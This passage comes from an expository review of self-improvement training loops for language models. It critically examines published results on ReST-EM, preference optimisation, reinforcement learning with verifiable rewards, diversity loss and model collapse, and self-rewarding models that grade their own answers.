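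Zeng and colleagues then adjusted the loop's settings between rounds. For each question, they computed a balance score,

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of selected solutions, *n′* is how many of them are correct and different from each other, and *n*\* is the number wanted per question. With *n*\* = 6, a selection of eight solutions with six correct scores 0.75, and a selection of two correct ones scores 0.33. Before every round, the researchers chose the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are, and the reward threshold that gave the best average score on 600 training questions. The temperature went from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 in the last.

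This raised pass@1 on MATH to 27.8 per cent, compared with 23.2 for the same loop with fixed settings, and raised pass@32 to 67.2. The advantage was smaller with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the adjusted loop reached 29.2 per cent and the best alternative reached 28.2. Even the adjusted loop seemed to be levelling off, because its balance score rose only from 0.673 to 0.679 over the last three rounds.

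### Easy questions and repeated questions

ReST-EM keeps at most ten solutions per question, which reduces the weight of easy questions, but they still outweigh hard ones. With 32 samples, a question the model solves 90 per cent of the time produces about 29 correct solutions, while one it solves 5 per cent of the time produces one or two. The easy question has 18 times as much influence on training without the cap, and about six times as much with it. Singh and colleagues do not report an uncapped run, so it is unknown how much the cap affects accuracy.

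Preference pairs have a different bias. Pang and colleagues took up to ten pairs from each GSM8K question, however many right solutions it had, and questions with no wrong solutions yielded no pairs. Their gains still shrank, so an excess of easy questions is at most one of several causes.

The clearest sign of overfitting comes from ReST-EM on code. Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2 on 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, and ran test cases on every answer. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Further rounds reduced accuracy on new APPS problems and on HumanEval, a separate programming test, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising linearly. The researchers suspect overfitting because MATH, which has about three times as many training questions, showed no such decline.

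Every round of ReST-EM starts from the original model, so weight changes accumulated over rounds cannot explain the decline. The remaining possible causes are the second round's training data, the amount of training on it, and chance. Chance is a real possibility because Singh and colleagues did not repeat their runs because of the cost. In another experiment, training on 4,000 MATH questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which they attributed to variation between runs.

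Restarting helps preserve other skills. Singh and colleagues compared it with continuing from the previous model, as an earlier loop called ReST does. Both versions did about equally well on APPS, but the one that restarted did much better on HumanEval.

Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes a chat model that improved overall but became worse at writing rhyming verse. Meta selected the training samples with a reward model trained on human preferences, which is less reliable than an answer key. In the early rounds of rejection sampling, it trained each new model only on samples from the previous one. The decline appeared in the third version, so Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data.

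### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer lets through some solutions with bad reasoning, and more of them when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40 per cent of questions and guesses among five options on the rest. It guesses correctly on another 12 per cent of questions, so 23 per cent of the solutions that pass the check contain reasoning that does not support the answer. If the model had to guess a four-digit number instead, almost none of the solutions that pass would contain such reasoning.

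Zelikman and colleagues found many such solutions on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. Typically, the model stated that the answer must have a certain property and asserted that one option had it, without further reasoning. They also tried sampling at higher temperatures instead of using hints, but this consistently produced worse models. The extra right answers often came from wrong reasoning, and on the addition task the written steps became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM because, in early tests, hints led to many more right answers with wrong reasoning.

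These solutions slow a loop but don't necessarily stop it. Pang and colleagues' model still gained nine points on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options. In a small study by Zelikman and colleagues, selecting solutions by their answers alone also improved the reasoning. Twenty people ranked explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30 per cent more likely to rank the trained model's explanation higher.

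### Unstable training with correct labels

Training can fail even if every label is correct. After Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on MATH with standard DPO, it scored 12.4 per cent, about the same as before. In another run, they first fine-tuned it on correct solutions, which raised its score to 16.8 per cent, but standard DPO then lowered it to 10.5 per cent.

The cause appears to be the weakness of DPO described earlier, that its loss can fall while both answers become less probable. On GSM8K, the probability of the right solutions dropped during training, although the margin over the wrong ones kept growing. Pang and colleagues fixed this by adding a second term to the loss for each right solution $y_w$,

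$$-\alpha\,\frac{\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the solution's length and α was 1. This term rewards the model directly for making right solutions more probable. After one round on the same GSM8K pairs, accuracy was 73.1 per cent with the term and 61.8 without it.

Reinforcement learning updates the model more often than these loops do, which gives instability more chances to develop. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, studied this with Qwen-2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming tasks. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. Lin trained the models with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that moves the weights in the direction

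$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

These rewards make right answers more likely, while wrong answers have no direct effect. The model wrote 16 new answers per problem as training went on, and the main runs had no KL penalty.

In a 200-step run of the 7B model with a single random seed, pass@1 rose from 25 to 81 per cent within the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. The type of problem and the reward stayed the same, so a change of task cannot explain the fall. Lin attributes it to training that narrowed the model onto brittle patterns that had earned rewards. The experiments tracked only pass@1 during training, so they did not test this explanation.

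The size of the fall is also uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, the score at each step is the share of correct answers among 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem. Suppose an unchanging model always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the others. Over 20 steps, it will almost certainly score 100 per cent at least once, and it has a three-in-four chance of scoring zero on the last step. Lin averages scores over five steps to show trends, which reduces this noise but does not remove it.

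Two of Lin's other runs suggest that the noise is large. Each resumed training for 20 steps. The run that started from the peak at step 50 ended at 81 per cent, and the one that started from the "collapsed" model at step 150 ended at zero. But their average scores over the 20 steps were close, at 27 and 24 per cent.

The second result comes from a test of KL penalties. Lin ran three versions of the training, with no penalty, a constant penalty or an increasing one, each for three consecutive stretches of 50 steps. All three versions finished the first stretch at 7 per cent or less, then began the second, supposedly from the same weights, at 56 per cent or more. A model cannot improve that much without training, so the scores probably differ because the model was tested on different problems. Lin's conclusion that KL penalties fail to prevent collapse depends on the same scores.

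### Ten campaigns and three remedies

Lin's main experiment consisted of ten "campaigns" of 20 gradient steps, each continuing from the one before. Lin tested three remedies:

- Early stopping starts each campaign from the best model of the previous campaign and limits its length to the step at which that peak occurred plus three, within a range of 8 to 20.
- Between-campaign memory, which Lin calls CARE, records how far each campaign fell from its peak. It resumes from the best model and shortens the next campaign after a bad result.
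- GRPO replaces REINFORCE. It measures each reward relative to the average for the 16 answers to the same problem, so training also makes wrong answers less likely.

The table gives the average pass@1 at the end of the tenth campaign, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where Lin reports them.

| Method | 3B model (per cent) | 7B model (per cent) | Seeds at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9 [2.1, 9.5] | 11.8 [5.2, 18.3] | 5 |
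| REINFORCE with memory | 9.5 [6.3, 12.7] | 13.8 [2.8, 27.3] | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2 | 22.2 [14.1, 28.0] | 3 |
| GRPO alone | 6.8 | 20.7 [15.7, 25.1] | 5 |
| GRPO with memory | 4.7 | 20.4 [10.9, 28.6] | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0 [0.0, 28.1] | 3 |

Lin concludes that memory helps the smaller model, while early stopping or GRPO helps the larger one. The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, or resampling the seeds many times and recording how much the average varies. This works poorly with so few seeds, because with three seeds the 95 per cent interval runs from the lowest score to the highest.

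The strongest statistical claim is that memory improves the 3B model. Lin gives an interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points for the difference between runs with the same seed. The five differences are 11.1, 10.2, 1.7, 1.7 and −1.6, so two seeds account for nearly all of the gain. A standard t-interval, which allows for the small sample, runs from −2.4 to 11.7 and includes zero. At 7B, the intervals for early stopping and for GRPO both overlap with the one for REINFORCE alone. Either method may well help, but the data are inconclusive.

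Lin also reports that scores still fell within campaigns under GRPO, by an average of 16.5 points from a campaign's peak to its end, compared with 17.6 under REINFORCE. This measure exaggerates decline, because the highest of about 20 noisy scores will usually be above the last one even if the model does not change. The average peak was only about 35 per cent, which suggests that each step's score covers more than one problem, so the noise may be smaller here than in the 200-step run.

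Results can depend heavily on where a run ends. For one seed, GRPO with early stopping finished the seventh campaign at 65 per cent and the next two at 33 to 34 per cent. The tenth campaign peaked at 35 per cent and ended at zero. Without that last campaign, GRPO with early stopping would have outperformed GRPO alone.

It is also unclear whether any of the methods improved on the untrained model. The 7B model scored 25.0 per cent before training, higher than every 7B average in the table, although the test problems may have been different. In shorter chains of five campaigns, both the scores and the ranking of the methods depended on which held-out problems were used. REINFORCE alone scored 12.3 per cent on one set and 41.5 per cent on another, while REINFORCE with memory scored 20.0 and 26.8 per cent.

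The study shows that a reliable test suite is not enough to make training stable, since results under these settings varied greatly from seed to seed. Its results are not enough to rank the remedies or identify the cause, and they provide little evidence about other models. The only run outside the Qwen family was 20 steps of Gemma-3-4B, whose score rose from 0 to 32.8 per cent and then fell back to 0. A stronger test would score every saved model on the same few hundred problems. With 400 problems and a true pass rate of 25 per cent, the standard error is about two points, small enough to tell a collapse from a set of hard problems.

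## Loss of diversity

A loop can only select from the answers its model produces, so if the model gives fewer kinds of answer, the next round has fewer kinds to select from. This narrowing often happens while accuracy is still rising, and a benchmark that scores one answer per question does not reveal it.

### How accuracy can rise while range shrinks

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each problem in a benchmark on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 20 per cent, and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Training then changes the model so that it always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 doubles to 40 per cent, but pass@10 drops to 40 per cent as well, because repeated attempts no longer change the outcome. The trained model does better with one or two attempts per problem, and the original does better with three or more.

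Sampling also loses rare answers, even if nothing selects against them. A correct approach with a probability of 1 per cent is absent from 100 samples 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Loops often draw fewer samples than that, so they miss it more often. If the next model learns to reproduce only what was in the sample, later rounds cannot select the missing approach.

### Self-improvement reversal

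In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) use the term "self-improvement reversal" for loops that raise pass@1 while other abilities decline. They trained three open models on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and the beginner-level Python problems in MBPP. In the first round, they fine-tuned each model on the solutions supplied with the benchmark. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers per training question, and the researchers used the known answers to label them right or wrong.

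The researchers compared three training schemes: fine-tuning on the right answers, DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and alternating between the two. Pass@1 generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. The table gives each scheme's accuracy after the first round and in its best later round. Because the researchers picked the best round by its test score, the gains are somewhat overstated.

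| Model and benchmark | Answer coverage | Round 1 (per cent) | Best with fine-tuning | Best with DPO | Best with alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.83 | 65.4 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.40 | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MATH | 0.17 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MBPP | 0.54 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.88 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
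| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.63 | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 0.14 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MBPP | 0.63 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.83 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GSM8K | 0.80 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, MATH | 0.28 | 15.3 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, MBPP | 0.55 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |

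Answer coverage is the share of correct answers among the first-round model's samples, averaged over questions. Wu and colleagues propose using DPO or alternation when coverage is above 0.5 and fine-tuning when it is below. The rule fits eleven of the twelve rows, all except Mistral-7B on MATH, where alternation did best despite a coverage of 0.14. However, the researchers found the rule in these same results and did not test it on new ones.

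The coverage figures are puzzling. LLaMA-2-7B has a coverage of 0.54 on MBPP but answers only 19 per cent of the test questions correctly with greedy decoding, and random samples are rarely that much better than greedy answers. The paper describes coverage as measured on the test set in one place and on the training set in another. Measuring it on the training set would explain the difference, because the model had already trained on those problems.

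Wu and colleagues then asked whether later versions of Mistral-7B could solve problems that the first-round model could not. They collected the test problems that a later model answered correctly and the first-round model answered incorrectly when each made one greedy attempt. When they sampled the first-round model up to 64 times on each of these problems, it solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the model to select right answers it could already produce.

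This evidence is weaker for CommonsenseQA than for GSM8K. Random guessing among CommonsenseQA's five options would almost certainly hit the right one within 64 attempts, but lucky guesses are much less likely in GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. The test also tends to include problems the first-round model could nearly solve, since a single failure is enough for a problem to be included. And a model that goes from solving a problem once in 64 attempts to solving it every time has improved in a way that matters to most users, even if it can't solve any new problems.

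The researchers measured diversity by the variety of word sequences, the similarity of whole answers computed with a separate language model, and, in mathematics, the share of distinct equations. Diversity fell over the rounds by all three measures under every scheme, for both right and wrong answers. Removing wrong answers alone would not make the right ones more alike, so something else must also be narrowing the output.

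They also trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on MATH algebra problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning and alternation reduced accuracy on these unfamiliar problems, while DPO raised it. To see who benefited, the researchers computed a disparity score,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}},$$

which rose under all three schemes. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that DPO improved easy problems at the expense of hard ones. The score alone cannot establish that. If accuracy rose from 50 to 60 per cent on level 1 and from 10 to 11 per cent on level 5, the disparity would grow from 0.80 to 0.82, although both levels had improved.

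A five-round run with LLaMA-2-70B on GSM8K produced a similar curve, with a decline after the fourth round and falling diversity. However, the 70B model's accuracy on MATH rose, unlike the 7B model's under the same alternating scheme. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better, but they also trained the 70B model differently, updating a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

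### Retraining without selection

Diversity can shrink even if a loop has no reward at all and simply trains each model on the last one's output. Shumailov and colleagues called the result "model collapse" in a 2024 *Nature* paper, although the decline can be gradual. A simple model shows how it arises. Let $p_i$ be the share of answers of type *i*, and let *D* be the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ in type:

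$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

Each round draws *n* answers, and the next model reproduces their shares exactly. Chance makes some types more common in the sample and others less common or absent, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) D_t.$$

Diversity halves in about 69 rounds with 100 answers per round, and in about seven rounds with 10. Eventually only one type of answer is left, and without selection it may not be a good one.

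Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can avoid this by adding new output to the old data instead of replacing it. In the simple model, suppose the pool already holds *t* batches of *n* answers, beginning with one written by people. The next batch makes up only 1/(*t* + 1) of the enlarged pool, so its random errors matter less each time:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n(t+1)^2}\right) D_t.$$

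These losses shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. With 100 answers per batch, the pool loses less than 1 per cent of its diversity on average, no matter how many rounds follow. A rare answer in the original data also never leaves the pool. Meta used a similar remedy for Llama 2, bringing back the best samples from earlier rounds. However, real models don't reproduce their data exactly, and accumulation doesn't correct the errors they add.

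*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested replacement on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose training data is public. In each of three rounds, each model generated a billion tokens of ordinary text and was then pretrained further on them. It started each text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a text in the original corpus.

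The average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the 7B model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the 13B model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was worse after three rounds in every case. When the researchers instead trained on a billion tokens from OLMo-2's second-stage pretraining corpus, the 7B model's average rose to 60.6 and the 13B model's stayed at 65.3, so the training settings do not explain the decline.

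In a separate one-round test, the 7B model generated three times as much text, and each of three filters kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The best filter only matched the original score of 59.9. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to the model, so it is a poor guide to whether the text is correct. A perplexity filter therefore gives the loop little generation-verification gap to learn from, while training errors can still harm the model.

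Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between diversity and benchmark scores, and concluded that poor quality was the more likely cause of the decline. GPT-4o chose the original corpus over the 7B model's unprompted text in 86 per cent of comparisons in the first round and 98 per cent in the third. However, their diversity score averaged the similarity between pairs of texts, which is a poor way to detect the loss of rare material. If 1 per cent of texts concern an unusual subject, only about 2 per cent of pairs include one.

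The researchers attribute successful self-training elsewhere to human-designed pipelines, whose prompts and filters bring outside knowledge into the loop. The experiments are good evidence that unselected text is harmful on its own, but they did not include a successful pipeline, so the explanation for success remains an inference. It is consistent with the loops that use answer keys, which supply information the model does not have.

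### What selection changes

Ferbach and colleagues analysed retraining on selected output in a 2024 paper on self-consuming generative models. In the idealised version, each round applies the KL-penalised solution from the first section, with β = 1 and a reference that resets each round. After *t* rounds, an answer's probability $p_t(y)$ is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$, where $p_0(y)$ is its original probability and $r(y)$ its reward. If *t* varies continuously, the average reward changes at the rate

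$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(r).$$

How much the loop's answers vary in reward limits how fast it can improve. Selection raises the average reward but eventually removes this variation, and improvement stops once all the remaining answers receive the same reward.

Developers want this loss of variance if the reward is reliable. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the formula multiplies the probability of every right answer to a question by the same factor. Right solutions keep their relative frequencies, and rare ones become more common. Exact selection by correctness therefore never lowers pass@k for any *k*. If pass@k falls in practice, the cause must be finite samples, imperfect training or interference between questions.

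### The pass@k crossover

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a self-improvement loop in which a verifier scores new answers from the model throughout training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open RLVR models with the models they were trained from on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

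The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models typically overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, increased into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32B model was about nine points ahead of the trained version at *k* = 128. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones, and that it often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

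They followed one run in detail, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows results on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Gradient steps | Pass@1 (per cent) | Pass@256 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only three more points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Some of the early gain probably came from better formatting, since the researchers note that untrained models often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses.

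The evidence for a narrower range also depends on the choice of algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and the GRPO results match those at step 150. Three of the six equalled or slightly exceeded the original model's pass@256 on the held-out problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500. In this experiment, RLVR could therefore more than double pass@1 with little or no loss of range, and the clear loss appeared with longer training.

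A model can reach a right answer by luck in 256 attempts, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the original model's 25 hardest solved problems had at least one valid solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The curves crossed in the same way for code, where guessing rarely passes a full set of tests.

The trained model mostly solves problems that the original model also solves. On AIME 2024, a competition of 30 problems, the original 7B model solved 23 and the trained one solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample from a coding benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, including one that the original had missed. A single new problem could be luck, but it shows why the result is a tendency and not a strict limit.

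### Entropy as a budget

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model more certain of each next token. Researchers track this with entropy, written *H*, which is zero when the model always considers one token certain. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that accuracy *R* followed entropy closely in runs that did nothing to control it:

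$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, reaching its ceiling of *b* − *a* when entropy is zero. On this view, a model stops improving once it has no variety left.

Policy-gradient training lowers entropy when it rewards tokens that were already likely, and raises it when it rewards unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues found that the first effect dominated throughout training. According to a summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, which covers eleven models, the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73 per cent of the entropy and produced 76 per cent of the eventual gain.

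A good fit alone would be weak evidence, because it is easy to fit a curve to two quantities that both change steadily in one direction. The forecasts are a better test, and according to the summary, constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an error of about 1 per cent.

However, the relation between entropy and accuracy seen in runs without entropy control may not hold when researchers control entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes runs in which the researchers adjusted the training to keep entropy near its original level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of a model trained without the adjustment. The lead is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, but the rise itself contradicts the idea that accuracy can improve only if entropy falls. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement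 Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) also report that controlling entropy produced better final models, which remained easier to train on new tasks.

A model can also regain its original entropy without regaining its original range of solutions. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the original model's, and its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. A higher temperature makes all of a model's choices more random, but it does not restore a particular solution whose probability training has reduced to almost nothing.

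### Whether RLVR can add new solutions

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to problems that the original model solves rarely, roughly between 0.2 and 10 per cent of the time. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But GRPO typically draws only about eight answers per problem, and there is a 92 per cent chance that all eight are wrong.

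GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a group of eight wrong answers produces no learning signal. Nothing then reinforces the rare correct solution, while updates for other problems keep changing the same weights. The correct solution may become much rarer before the model samples it. Zhou presents this account as idealised. It explains how pass@k can fall even though exact selection would raise it.

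Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from it. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent lifts its pass@256 from 23 to 40 per cent. Raising it from 12.5 to 100 per cent adds nothing measurable, because the model was already almost certain to solve the problem in 256 attempts. They argue that most RLVR updates concern problems like this, so the updates can hardly improve pass@256 but can still narrow the range of the model's outputs.

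To test this, Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The success rate on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 per cent over the same epochs. The extra training mainly made the model better at problems it had trained on, much like the later steps in the run by Yue and colleagues.

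Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that, early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it stopped solving a larger number that the original had solved. They argue that the average hides these gains. But a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it solves a problem 0.2 per cent of the time, it will fail all 256 attempts 60 per cent of the time, so sampling the same model twice would also make some problems appear to become solvable and others appear to be lost.

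Their other experiment is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. When they trained on problems with higher success rates, pass@256 fell, and it fell further as the success rate increased. Wrong answers carry a reward of −1 in this setup, so the first version presumably raised pass@256 by making common wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. That could make rare solutions more likely to be sampled without the model learning anything new.

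Zhou recommends almost the opposite for these problems. His method samples the original model eight times on each problem and applies GRPO only if at least one answer is right. On the remaining problems, it uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, both pass@1 and pass@k at large *k* were higher than with ordinary GRPO.

The two remedies may be compatible, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, while the training method Yuan, Chen and colleagues use does. Zhou also selects problems with the original model, while Yuan, Chen and colleagues use the current one. A direct comparison would need the same training method and problems for both remedies. Without one, the results support protecting or improving rare solutions but do not settle which to do.

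It is also unclear whether much longer training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave that question to future work, and the declines in these experiments came from repeating a small set of problems. At 128 problems per step, their 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the 2,000 training problems, while Yuan, Chen and colleagues made 20 passes through MATH. Neither run tested a steady supply of new problems at the edge of the model's ability.

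The clearest gains in range came with outside help. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had a higher pass@k than the original model at every *k* tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near or beyond a model's limit, adds guidance from a teacher and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. These results show that reinforcement learning can preserve a wider range, but not that a model can widen its range alone, because the teacher supplies solutions that the model would rarely or never have sampled.

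## When the model judges its own answers

When a model grades its own answers, training changes the judge along with the answers. A model that writes better answers may also grade better, and then each round would help the next. But nothing outside the loop corrects the judge if its grading gets worse.

### Llama 2 70B as author and judge

Yuan and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 2 70B. In the first round, they used ordinary fine-tuning on 3,200 examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading, data that came largely from people. To produce the grading examples, a model fine-tuned on the good answers scored responses that people had already ranked, and the researchers kept the gradings that agreed with the human ranking. In the second and third rounds, the model graded its own answers, and the researchers trained it with DPO on the best and worst, as described in the first section.

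The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 chatbot requests. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and picks the better one.

| Llama 2 70B | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (per cent) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them (per cent) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
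| GSM8K (per cent) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (per cent) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (per cent) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The win rate doubled over two rounds of DPO, and the loop had not saturated when the experiment ended. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, GPT-4 chose the third-round model over the second-round model in 47.7 per cent of cases, chose the second-round model in 12.5 per cent, and judged the rest ties.

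Judging improved much less. Before the model saw any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1 per cent of pairs. The grading examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of DPO together added 3.0. The test contained only about 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Two of the paper's five measures of judging did not improve in the third round. Most of the judge's improvement therefore came from the human rankings, and the evidence that the loop improved it further is weak.

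In the bottom rows of the table, scores fell on four of the five benchmarks in the paper's main comparison and stayed level on the fifth, MMLU. Yuan and colleagues consider performance roughly maintained and note that their prompts had little to do with these tasks. Still, a judge that grades chat answers for usefulness and clarity will not detect a slow loss of arithmetic skill or factual knowledge.

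The researchers saved the model every 200 steps and used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training.

### How much of the gain comes from length

Answers became 2.3 times as long over the same two rounds. Language-model judges, including GPT-4, tend to favour longer answers, so some of the rise in win rate may reflect length alone, a possibility Yuan and colleagues raise. In their human evaluation, the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model produced them. They also favoured the later rounds, but people may share the preference for longer answers.

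Later experiments also report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Comparing the gain in this rate with the gain in the raw win rate gives a rough idea of how much length matters. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that one round with the model as judge raised the raw win rate of Zephyr, a 7B model, by 7.1 points and its length-controlled win rate by 2.7. For an 8B Llama 3 model, the gains were 5.8 and 2.1 points. In both cases, a little over a third of the gain remained after correcting for length.

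In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect of length. Four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B raised the raw win rate by 13.7 points and the length-controlled win rate by 11.2. Length can therefore explain most of the gain in one loop and little of it in another. The paper on the original 70B experiment gives no length-controlled win rates, so length's share of the gain there is unknown.

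### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues directly trained only the model's answers, so any change in its judging was a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that also trains the judging. The model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, writes answers, grades them, and compares its own gradings as a "meta-judge".

In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 new prompts and grades every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge compares the gradings of the answer whose scores vary most, two at a time and in both orders. These comparisons produce a rating for each grading, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated gradings form a DPO pair. The model trains on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers.

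The loop also limits length when it selects the answers. If a prompt's scores run from $S_{\min}$ to $S_{\max}$, every answer scoring at least

$$S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

counts as good, and the shortest of these becomes the preferred answer. A matching band at the bottom supplies the rejected answer, which is the longest one in the band. With scores from 3 to 5 and ρ = 0.4, the shortest answer scoring 4.2 or more goes up against the longest scoring 3.8 or less. This worked well enough to keep the average length near 2,000 characters for four rounds.

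The researchers ran the same loop without judge training for comparison. Both versions started from a model fine-tuned on grading examples.

| Llama 3 8B (per cent) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, answers trained | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Length-controlled win rate, answers and judge trained | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
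| Agreement with human rankings, answers trained | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Agreement with human rankings, answers and judge trained | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

Even the simpler loop gained 10 points with its answers held at a steady length, which is good evidence that self-rewarding can do more than make answers longer. It is less clear that training the judge helps. The two loops were less than a point apart after three rounds, so nearly all of the final difference comes from the fourth. The judge received no training in the third and fourth rounds, and by the end its agreement with people had returned to its starting level.

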